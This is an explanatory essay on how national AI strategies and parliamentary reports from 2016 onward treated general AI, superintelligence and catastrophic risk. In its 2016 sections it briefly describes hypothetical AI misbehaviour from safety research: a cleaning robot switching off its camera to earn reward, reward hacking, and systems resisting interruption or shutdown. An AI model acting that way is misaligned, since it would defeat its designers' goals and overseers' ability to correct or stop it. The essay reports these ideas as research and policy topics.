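# How national AI strategies treated general AI, and what changed after 2022

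## What a national AI strategy is and how it can treat general AI

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's aims for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI). Most strategies combine research funding, training, data policy, help for industry, plans for public services and ethical principles. Governments began to publish them in 2016 and 2017, when AI in everyday use mostly recognised images and speech or recommended products. By 2025 more than sixty countries had one.

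Only a small part of this material concerns AI as capable as a person or more capable, or catastrophes that AI might cause. But official views on those subjects changed considerably in ten years. In October 2016 the White House concluded that such concerns should have little impact on policy. In September 2026 a US order made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for everything that US law defines as AI. Tracing the change takes care because governments put their views into documents of very different legal weight, and the same brief mention of "general AI" can be backed by a programme or by nothing.

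### What counts as a strategy, and how many exist

There is no agreed list of national AI strategies. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared those of China, the United States, France and Germany. It included any document that a government in office had labelled and published as an AI strategy between 2016 and 2020, if it contained at least some policy measures. Under that rule, the French "strategy" consists of an expert report, a speech by President Macron and a web page, and the American one includes the summary of a 2018 White House summit with industry. The documents also vary in length and authorship. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) lists fourteen, from China's plan at 28 pages to the French report at 154. Most came from ministries, but India's came from the government's think tank, NITI Aayog, and the Canadian entry came from the Information and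 Communications Technology Council, a not-for-profit organisation.

Sources can disagree about whether even a well-known document is a national AI strategy. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, describes *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, as a broad AI strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025), two analysts at the US research organisation RAND, argue that the plan outlines short- and medium-term steps, and that the country still lacks a comprehensive strategy that would also prepare for general AI and superintelligence.

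Counts of national AI strategies are therefore approximate. The 2021 edition of the AI Index names Canada's 2017 strategy as the world's first and reports more than thirty others by December 2020. Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021), in *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?*, had already found thirty-four by January 2020. They also note that the United States and South Korea issued plans in 2016 without declaring them national AI plans, which is probably why Canada is credited with the first. The figure of over sixty by 2025 comes from Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, who mention it only in passing, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. Larger numbers are usually counts of something else. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database, covers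 more than eighty jurisdictions and organisations, but it includes AI policies of every kind.

More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Costa Rica, according to Stanford HAI. But fewer than a third of developing countries had a strategy, according to UN Trade and Development findings reported by eTrade for all.

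### Which documents bind anyone

A national AI strategy is not normally legally binding. A ministry that misses a target in its own strategy breaks no law, and a company that ignores the strategy loses at most a grant. A parliamentary report is not binding either. In such a report, a committee of legislators takes evidence and makes recommendations, which the government may reject. The two can be hard to tell apart, as with the French report of 2018. Its lead author, the mathematician Cédric Villani, was a member of parliament, but the prime minister commissioned the report, and scholars now treat it as the core of France's strategy.

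Unlike a strategy, a law binds companies and citizens as well as officials, courts can enforce it, and undoing it takes another vote. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Some governments can also bind companies without a vote in parliament, as China did with the 2025 rules its regulators issued on labelling AI-generated content. The consultancy Oxera's *AI Policy Map* (2026) lists such texts under "regulation", separately from legislation.

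An executive order is an instruction from the US president that federal agencies must follow. It binds companies directly only where a statute gives the president power over them. Otherwise, it affects them through what agencies buy, fund or ask for. A president can issue an order quickly, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. In January 2025, President Trump issued an order rescinding earlier AI directives.

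Summit declarations have the least legal force. They are political promises between governments, and courts do not enforce them. The World Bank describes non-binding principles of this sort as agile but often lacking clear rights or responsibilities. Whether a country signs is still some evidence of its government's position, particularly when it declines. At the Paris summit in February 2025, sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

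A policy's legal force is a poor guide to its effect. A strategy with a large budget can change more than a law that no agency has the staff to enforce. Much therefore depends on whether a government has expert staff, money, computing power, access to companies' models, legal powers and regular monitoring, which the literature on government calls policy capacity.

### The terms

Narrow AI is built for particular tasks, such as reading X-rays or routing lorries. General AI, often shortened to AGI, is at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Some strategies call these "weak" and "strong" AI, which can be confusing because the philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Governments generally use the phrase to mean breadth of ability and take no view about minds. Definitions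 of general AI also differ. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines it as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which leaves out many other things people can do.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. "Super Intelligence", capitalised and in quotation marks, is the US government's new label for all AI, including narrow systems.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is the extreme case, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it is one of several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A narrow system for designing proteins might help someone make a pathogen while staying under that person's control, so a government can take catastrophic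 risk from AI seriously without believing in general AI.

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models, usually frontier ones, and advise ministers on their risks.

The remaining term, "general-purpose AI model", is the easiest to misread. In the AI Act it means, roughly, a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The model doesn't have to match a person. The largest version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, can summarise a contract, translate a letter, answer questions about history and write a short program, which is enough range to meet the EU's definition.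 But it can take in only about three thousand words at a time and learns nothing from one conversation to the next, so it couldn't learn an office job over a few months, as a new employee would. It is plainly not general AI. A law may therefore set many duties for general-purpose models and still contain no position on general AI.

### Five treatments of general AI

Government documents deal with general AI in five ways. The sentences in the table are invented.

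| Treatment | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | No mention of general AI | "The ministry will fund AI for crop forecasting, hospital rotas and port traffic." |
| Excluded | A mention, after which the document leaves general AI out of scope | "This strategy concerns weak AI only." |
| Deferred | The government considers general AI and judges it too distant to matter now | "General AI is decades away and calls for no measures at present." |
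| Acknowledged | The document names general AI or its risks and attaches no task | "Some experts expect general AI within twenty years, and its effects could be profound." |
| Acted on | The government assigns a body, a budget or a duty | "The safety institute will test new models each year for signs of general AI and report to the cabinet." |

Excluding general AI from a strategy and deferring it look alike in the text, but they commit a government to different things. An exclusion is a decision about scope. Its drafters might think general AI is impossible, or think it is near but another ministry's responsibility, and the text doesn't show which. A deferral rests on a forecast. If the forecast turns out wrong, the government loses its reason for doing nothing, so it is fair to ask whether anyone was responsible for checking the forecast.

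A statement counts as action rather than acknowledgement if it gives somebody something to do. "The government takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously" is an acknowledgement, while "The chief scientist will report on that risk every spring" is a modest action. The classification therefore depends on what a government commits to do, not on how alarmed it sounds. It doesn't depend on legal force either, because a non-binding strategy can set up an office and a binding law can fail to mention general AI.

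The same five words can describe how a strategy treats superintelligence, catastrophic risk and loss of control, and one document may treat each differently. For example, a government could use its strategy to fund tests of whether frontier models help people make biological weapons, but leave general AI for a later decade. It would then have acted on a catastrophic risk and deferred general AI.

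### Goal, danger or both

The five treatments do not show whether a government wants general AI. "The research council will spend 200 million on a laboratory to build general AI" and "The regulator will stop any training run that could produce general AI" both fully count as action. A second question for each document is therefore whether it presents general AI as a goal, a danger or both.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts to show how widely positions differ in the broader debate about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, presents it as a threat to human survival and calls for international limits. The investor Marc Andreessen presents technological acceleration, including AI, as the way to abundance and sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research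 Institute, which studies the harms of existing systems, rejects both views and asks who holds power over the technology today. One text per camp is a small sample, and none of the three is a government document. Still, the third position suggests that when a national strategy covers bias, surveillance and working conditions but omits general AI, its drafters may have left it out deliberately because they consider it a distraction.

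A strategy can coherently treat general AI as both a goal and a danger. A government may hope that general AI will cure diseases and also fear that it will escape control. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that properly aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims fit human interests, could do great good. When a strategy takes both views, it matters which one it funds. If it pays for faster development and only discusses the danger in a paragraph, it is acting only on the goal.

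### Strategies as signals

Bareis and Katzenbach call national AI strategies a "hybrid of policy and discourse" because they allocate money and set rules, but also tell a story about the future that is meant to motivate people. The four countries they studied told much the same story, in which AI is inevitable and will change everything, rival nations are racing for it, and the country therefore needs leadership. But the governments' proposals for using AI differed widely. Such stories have effects of their own, because shared expectations attract investment and give officials a reason to act. They can also constrain leaders, who gradually lose the choice of whether to act on a bold promise once industry and citizens expect them to keep it.

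Bareis and Katzenbach mention general AI only briefly in their article, as an example of a technological "myth" that always seems about to arrive. They borrow the word from the sociologist Vincent Mosco, who is concerned with why people believe a myth rather than whether it is true. This is a reasonable way to study rhetoric, but it is less useful for judging whether a government's forecast was right. They were also writing in 2021, before the systems that changed many officials' minds appeared.

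Fatima and colleagues make the point about audiences more formally, using signalling theory from economics. The standard example is a job applicant who knows more about their own ability than the employer does and uses a degree to show it. Here the government is the sender, and the receivers include its citizens, other countries, research centres and international bodies. Signals differ in whether the sender meant to send them and whether they are true. A budget already allocated to AI research is a deliberate and true signal. A promise to involve citizens in AI policy, in a country where they have hardly any say in policy, is deliberate and untrue. Such signals are called opportunistic. A government can also reveal true information unintentionally, or send false information with no clear intent.

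To apply this, they compared the contents of thirty-four plans with indicators of each country's politics and technology. They conclude that more democratic countries are more likely to prioritise ethics and governance, especially where the technology base is weak. This finding deserves some caution because the simple correlation between democracy and coverage of governance was only about 0.2, and the result depends on a method that looks for combinations of conditions. They also did not check whether governments kept individual promises, and instead inferred whether a claim was truthful from whether it fitted the country's circumstances. They did not code general AI as a theme.

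The idea of signalling is sound enough without those results, and it changes how one should read the five treatments. If a strategy doesn't mention general AI, that is only weak evidence that the government doubts it. A ministry of economic affairs that wants to attract investors has little reason to discuss human extinction, whatever its staff think privately, and a government worried about a rival's progress may prefer to keep its assessment secret. Mentioning superintelligence is also weak evidence that a government is acting on it, because a sentence is easy to write and can make the government look far-sighted to voters or formidable to competitors. Money, staff and legal duties require more commitment, so they are harder to fake. Even these need checking after the announcement, since a government can found an institute and then underfund it. Stanford HAI similarly cautions that its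 map of national strategies, which records what governments have published, should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

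## 2016: the White House decides that general AI should hardly affect policy

In May 2016, during Barack Obama's last year as president, the White House set up a subcommittee to advise on artificial intelligence. It was part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, and its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including NASA and the CIA. The council published the subcommittee's conclusions that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report is an unusually explicit case of deferral, in which the officials considered general AI, gave reasons for thinking it distant, and concluded that it should barely affect government policy.

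### The workshops and the submissions

Officials held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. Four of the workshops covered law, social good, the future of AI and the economy. The fifth, co-hosted by Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was about safety and control. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke there. He was the first author of a new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster, or switch off its own camera if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. The council took such problems seriously enough to reproduce the paper's list of them at length and urge engineers to build a mature field of AI safety engineering, as aviation and nuclear power had done.

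The White House also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses by late July. According to the National Science and Technology Council, commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time. They disagreed sharply on the long-term questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, published excerpts from fourteen responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI chose responses that addressed safety and the long term, so the excerpts show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

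Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide public, proposed four research topics that he considered ready for funding:

- Scalable oversight: keeping a learning system on course when people can check its work only rarely.
- Interruptibility: removing any incentive for a system to resist when people try to stop it.
- Reward hacking: preventing a system from meeting the letter of its objective in a destructive way, such as causing problems in order to earn rewards for solving them.
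- Value learning: inferring what users want without asking them directly, even though people don't always act rationally.

MIRI sent in two responses. In one, Andrew Critch argued that machine learning researchers were used to building something and seeing what happened, which would be a poor way to approach a superintelligent machine. In the other, Nate Soares wrote that the danger was machines pursuing their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals did not match what people had intended. He was trying to correct the common picture of machines becoming conscious and rebelling. The US Chamber of Commerce's response relied on a similar picture when it dismissed fears of rogue AI because, it said, they assume machines can become sentient.

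The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It said successes such as the Go program AlphaGo had misled people into thinking that AI had general, human-level intelligence. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It also warned that overestimating AI leads people to use it carelessly, and that the disappointment afterwards can lead to a backlash against research. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs" and argued that officials should avoid alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify.

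The two sides disagreed more about the forecast than about policy. Soares recommended against broad regulation and asked for research and for incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race. Despite its scepticism, AAAI called safety research urgent and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. That is arguably more intrusive than anything in the excerpts from MIRI's responses. The worry also extended beyond nonprofits. A respondent from Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". When the White House report came out, MIRI called its recommendations on general AI "reasonable". Officials who wanted to leave long-term fears out of policy in 2016 were therefore not rejecting demands for laws from the people who held those fears.

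### The argument

The main passage on general AI takes up about a page. In it the council's Committee on Technology describes the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines leave people far behind, and it accepts that the worst outcome would be human extinction. A footnote adds that such explosive growth may not be possible. The committee then reasons roughly as follows:

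1. General AI will not arrive for at least decades.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to build capacity for the later, speculative risks is to tackle the milder risks already visible, such as those to security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on long-term capabilities.

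The committee therefore concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". A few lines later it says, more mildly, that these concerns should not be the "main driver" of AI policy. Many people who worried about superintelligence in 2016 could have accepted the milder version, since few of them thought superintelligence should come before everything else.

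The claim that the same policies are right either way depends mostly on the forecast that general AI is far off. If the claim is true, the conclusion follows whatever the arrival date, but hardly anyone would believe it if general AI were due in five years. The claim about building capacity is instead a prediction about what agencies would learn from handling present risks, and only their later record can settle it.

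### Was general AI at least decades away?

The forecast is firmest in the report's introductory letter, which calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, or before late 2036. The committee based its view on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts.

The report's own evidence is weaker than that. A footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only fourteen years away, to centuries in the future. The report also cites a 2014 survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. Of those who answered, 80 percent thought human-level general AI would come eventually, and half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040.

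An even chance of general AI by 2040 is compatible with "decades" but hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. Suppose a respondent in 2016 gives a 50 percent chance by 2040 and thinks that, as long as general AI has not arrived, its chance of arriving is the same each year. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is then 1 − 0.5^(20/24), or about 44 percent. If the respondent instead expects the yearly chance to rise steadily from zero, it is still about 38 percent. Reaching "very unlikely" requires either placing nearly all of the 50 percent between 2036 and 2040 or disregarding the survey.

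There were reasons to discount it. The council called the predictions highly uncertain, and the field had a long history of over-optimism. Of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most had expected general AI within 20 years. The council also cited a review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. But that finding counts against confident forecasts of late arrival as much as early arrival. On this evidence, the committee could have said that nobody knew, but it had no good basis for saying "very unlikely".

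AI's abilities in late 2026 make the forecast look worse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

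The forecast has not strictly failed, because its twenty years run until 2036 and the committee took general AI to mean success across the full range of cognitive tasks, not just software. But the committee also wrote that a "broad chasm" separated the AI of its day from general AI, and that attempts to cross it had made little progress over many decades. Halfway through the period, that description no longer fits. A forecaster with today's evidence would not call general AI by 2036 very unlikely.

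### Would the policies have been the same?

The committee did not list the policies it had in mind, so the simplest way to test its claim is to list some and ask whether fears about general AI would affect them.

| Policy | If the fears are unjustified | If the fears are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking large concentrations of computing power | Of some use for trade and energy planning | Needed to know who could train a dangerous system |
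| Testing models before release | Regulators can test the finished product, such as a car or a medical device | Someone must test the general model itself, perhaps before its developer uses it internally |
| Guarding trained models against theft | Mostly the company's own commercial concern | A national security concern, because nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Power to halt training or use | A costly obstacle to useful technology | An emergency power worth having in advance |
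| Agreements with rival countries | Common standards and shared research | Limits that each side can verify |

The policies differ in every row, and in most rows the policy that suits one case has a real drawback in the other. A power to halt training would slow useful work without any benefit if the fears were groundless, but not having it could be disastrous if they weren't. The claim that policy would be almost the same leaves out this trade-off.

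The committee's claim was probably close to true for a year or two, but not over the medium term. The committee had qualified it with "near-to-medium term" and "almost exactly", and in 2016 several of these measures would have had little to apply to. No model then available could do a programmer's job, and an inspector of large computing clusters would have found mostly search engines, advertising systems and weather models. Some measures, such as hiring technical experts and improving cybersecurity, also make sense whether or not policymakers plan for general AI. But governments began to adopt versions of the first two measures in the table within about seven years. Even in 2016, the committee overlooked that Soares had already asked policymakers to discourage races between developers. Discouraging them matters much more if the technology could escape control.

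A month after the report appeared, Bill Hibbard (2016) named another such policy in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. (OSTP is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which led the work.) He objected to a passage that likened the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He reasoned that minds have a physical basis, so technology would eventually produce better ones. Artificial brains would then vary in intelligence as much as buildings vary in size. People with money would buy more intelligence and use it to make more money, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important policy discussions.

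Hibbard thought the officials made weak recommendations because they underestimated AI. They wanted transparency when state and local governments use federal money to buy systems that make decisions about individuals. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse every powerful AI system, as the United States already did for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He conceded that openness could help people with bad intentions, and he expected companies and the military to complain that it would weaken them against competitors. He suspected that the officials were knowingly understating AI to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence.

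The best reply is that Hibbard's argument shows only that machines can surpass people, and a government choosing this year's policies needs some idea of when. The mind could have a physical basis and machines could still take three hundred years to surpass it. Alan Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, supplies the rest of this reply in his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, written a few days before Hibbard's piece. Bundy thought that the officials had "wisely" ignored the prospect of machines supplanting people, and he called the systems of the day "idiot savants". People naturally but wrongly assume that a narrow AI program that plays world-class Go could at least drive a car, because every intelligence they had met before was a general one.

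This was a fair description of AlphaGo. But Bundy also saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future, and the reply is much less convincing without that forecast. Hibbard was right that the choice of policy depended on how capable AI would become. His proposal to detect powerful systems must have looked odd beside recommendations on open data, but it has held up better than the rest of the exchange.

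### The milestones

To plan how to check their forecast, the officials asked researchers at the workshops how a government could tell that general AI might be approaching. The National Science and Technology Council sorted the answers into three kinds.

Some researchers expected general AI to emerge gradually, as single systems learned to handle a wider range of less structured tasks. AI has passed this milestone for work done on a computer, where the same model can now draft a contract, repair a program and teach chemistry. But the council's own example was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person, and such a robot probably does not exist yet.

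Another milestone was a single method that could do the work of several. In 2016 engineers still used different techniques for different problems, and the council thought this was one reason nobody could extend a narrow system into a general one. AI has clearly passed this milestone too. Large neural networks trained on very large amounts of data now translate, transcribe speech, describe pictures and write software, all of which used to need separate methods.

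The remaining answer was that progress depended on solving particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned in one task to learn another much faster. The council gave the example of a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Ordinary chatbots can do all of this, so AI has met both the general milestone and the council's example.

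Passing these milestones does not prove that general AI has arrived, and the researchers had offered them only as signs that it might be coming. The council recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for milestones, keep the list up to date and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to monitor other countries and companies to warn the government when a milestone was near. It foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and monitoring harder. But nobody attached a threshold or a response to the milestones, and the council did not say what senior officials should do if they learned that two of the three signs had appeared. Whatever became of the task later, assigning it to a named body was a modest action on general AI in a document that otherwise defers the subject.

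### What the research plan did with general AI

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) came out with the main report and sets priorities for federally funded research. One priority is "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which here means general AI rather than the EU's later legal category with a similar name. The plan says that most researchers thought general AI was decades away but that there was no "general consensus", whereas the main report bases its forecast on a consensus of experts. Although both documents forecast that general AI would take decades, the plan draws a different conclusion, that it needed sustained public research because companies were unlikely to pay for work with such a distant return.

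The plan also has a paragraph on long-term safety, which takes up the very scenario that the main report kept out of policy. AI systems might one day improve themselves by rewriting their own software. The drafters called for research on four safeguards:

- Designs that monitor a system and check that its behaviour still fits its makers' original goals.
- Ways to confine a system while people evaluate it.
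- Methods by which a system can infer its users' values and intentions.
- Values that provably survive when the system modifies itself.

Bostrom had asked for the third of these in his submission, where he also proposed research on interruptibility, a related problem.

The plan set objectives for the whole executive branch and left agencies to pursue them within their own missions and budgets. The government spent about 1.1 billion dollars on unclassified AI research in 2015, but the plan reserved no part of any budget for general AI or long-term safety. It was consistent with the main report, which had also recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges. Together, the two documents treated general AI as a subject for scientists but not yet for regulators. This was sensible if the forecast was right, but it relied on somebody noticing when regulators needed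 to take up the subject.

### London and *Wired*, 12 October 2016

The letter introducing the White House report is dated 12 October 2016. On the same day, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its own report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee had taken up the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited Google DeepMind, the laboratory that had built AlphaGo.

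The MPs agreed with the Americans that current AI was narrow, but made no forecast of their own. They recorded a continuing debate about when general AI might come and whether it was possible at all, and quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". In the terms used for strategies, this is an acknowledgement, because the MPs assigned nobody a task on general AI in particular. Most of their discussion of safety concerned the more immediate problem that engineers had no reliable way to verify systems that keep learning after release. They also mentioned one piece of research with longer-term uses, a "kill switch" that DeepMind was working on with Oxford academics to let people interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid interruption.

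The MPs' main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles, advise the government and encourage public debate. A permanent commission could have revisited the question of general AI as the evidence changed, without first settling when it would arrive. In that respect the British approach was sounder than the American one. But the MPs could only recommend a commission, while the American officials were writing for their own administration.

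Also on 12 October, as MIT News reported, *Wired* magazine published online a conversation between Obama and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. In extracts reproduced by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, Obama said he had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile states and other attackers who might use AI to break into computer systems. His examples were an algorithm that brings down the stock market and one designed only to penetrate the nuclear codes and launch missiles. The catastrophic AI risk he had in mind therefore came from specialised systems, and he regarded it as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity.

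He was more relaxed about general AI. MIRI quotes him as seeing "some prudence" in benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing, so that people could see it coming three or five decades later and deal with it. Ito said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could monitor. Obama joked that somebody would just have to stay close to the power cord. That would work only if people recognised the moment in time and the machine did nothing to stop them. Bostrom's submission had asked the White House to fund research on interruptibility, which concerns the second condition.

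## 2017 to 2022: most strategies plan for narrow AI, and Britain's names a larger risk

Most governments that published AI strategies in the six years after the White House report also planned mainly for narrow AI. Germany used a definition of AI that excluded general AI, and France's advisers thought general AI was too far off to plan for. China and Russia listed it as a research subject. But in September 2021, Britain's government named general AI as a long-term risk and told an office to assess it.

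### The first wave

The German strategy of November 2018 excludes general AI most clearly. The federal government described two schools of AI research, "strong" (general) and "weak" (narrow), and based its policy on the weak approach. Excluding general AI reveals little about what officials expected of it. It also meant that no later advance could prove the strategy wrong, so nobody had a particular reason to reopen the question.

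In March 2018, Cédric Villani's mission in France published *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues), which treated superintelligence partly as a cultural import. Its introduction, reproduced on the website AI for Humanity, mentions "the myth of Singularity and transhumanism" among the ideas behind new stories and fears about AI. (The singularity is the supposed moment when self-improving machines surpass people.) It adds that some of the most prominent people in AI had promoted these views, and that many in Europe regarded Silicon Valley as a mindset to adopt.

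The technical judgement is in a companion paper that explains AI to the public, where Mission Villani called strong AI "highly unlikely anytime soon". It said that anyone who doubted this needed only a short conversation with the most advanced chatbot. That was a good test in 2018, when chatbots soon lost track of a conversation, and unlike most forecasts it came with a way for readers to check it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a short conversation was no longer evidence that strong AI was very far away, and a ministry that had kept running the test would have noticed within days. Passing the test did not show that strong AI was close, because a fluent chatbot may still fail at many other tasks.

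India's 2018 paper addresses general AI only in definitions, which distinguish it from narrow AI and describe superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". Its proposals concern healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport. Japan's strategy of March 2017 likewise measures progress by where people use AI, with a roadmap that runs from separate applications in each sector to services that connect them. The Japanese government set a more ambitious aim outside that strategy in 2020, when its Moonshot research programme adopted the goal of robots that learn autonomously and act alongside people by 2050.

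China's government took a modest step towards general AI by including it in a research programme. The State Council, China's cabinet, dated its plan 8 July 2017 (China Justice Observer, 2017) and released it on 20 July (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level of AI by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030. Its long list of basic research topics includes the mathematics and theory of data-driven general AI. The plan's better-known passages are about industry, and one item in a list is weak evidence of how much funding general AI received.

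Russia's strategy, which President Putin approved by decree in October 2019, has a fuller passage on general AI. It calls "universal (strong)" AI a complex scientific problem spanning the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities, and includes its creation among the aims of basic research. The strategy also warns that solving the problem could have negative as well as positive consequences, but the research it calls for is directed at creating strong AI rather than at addressing its dangers.

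In June 2019, the US National Science and Technology Council updated its 2016 research plan. The update kept general AI and long-term safety as research subjects, even though President Trump had reversed much of Obama's policy.

| Document | What it contains on general AI | Treatment | Goal or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 | One item in a list of basic research topics | Acted on, modestly | Goal |
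| France, 2018 | A forecast that strong AI is very far off | Deferred | Neither, mostly a source of myths |
| India, 2018 | Definitions of general AI and superintelligence | Acknowledged | Neither |
| Germany, 2018 | A choice of weak over strong AI | Excluded | Neither |
| United States, 2019 | Research on general AI and on long-term safety | Acted on, through research | Both |
| Russia, 2019 | Basic research towards strong AI, with a warning | Acted on, through research | Both, with action on the goal |

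In half of the documents in the table, officials asked scientists to work on general AI, so the table does not support the common view that governments had never heard of it when they wrote their early strategies. But officials did not treat it as a reason to monitor companies or prepare for an emergency, and a research priority without a budget line commits a government to very little.

### The House of Lords and the "mundane" risks

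Unlike these strategies, a British parliamentary inquiry shows how its drafters weighed the evidence, because Parliament publishes what witnesses tell it. In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a thirteen-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee received 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses, visited DeepMind and met researchers in Cambridge who study AI's long-term opportunities and risks. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out in April 2018.

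The members must have encountered the subject of superintelligence. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists Nick Bostrom among the witnesses for its first eight questions, beside the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which researches threats to human survival, also sent evidence. Its *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) has three parts. The first argues that the distribution of AI's benefits matters as well as their size. The second, offered mainly as an answer to the committee's question about ethics, considers how future advances in AI might pose catastrophic risk. The third warns that government intervention could make the problem worse as well as better.

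Other witnesses dismissed such fears. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, Wallace wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He found "little to no evidence" for "hyperbolic fears" that included mass unemployment, loss of privacy, bias and human extinction.

The committee did not fully accept either submission. It made many recommendations about bias and privacy. But early in its report it said that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow AI unless otherwise stated, because progress had come in narrow systems and these were likely to affect people's lives most, while there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. The only footnote supporting that judgement cites Wooldridge's written evidence. In the summary, the committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that AI's real opportunities and risks were "far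 more mundane, yet still pressing".

The committee was mostly right about progress, given what a careful outsider could see in early 2018. The best-known successes were still in games and in recognising images and speech. Researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design later language models are based on, in June 2017, the same month the Lords appointed the committee. Few specialists saw at the time where it would lead, and the committee's thirteen legislators could hardly have been expected to.

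The conclusion about risk does not follow as easily, because the committee considered what was likely to have the greatest impact, while CSER was asking about the worst that could happen. An unlikely outcome can still be worth monitoring if it would be severe enough. The members could have kept their focus on narrow AI and still recommended that somebody report every year or two on whether progress towards general AI had begun, but they did not.

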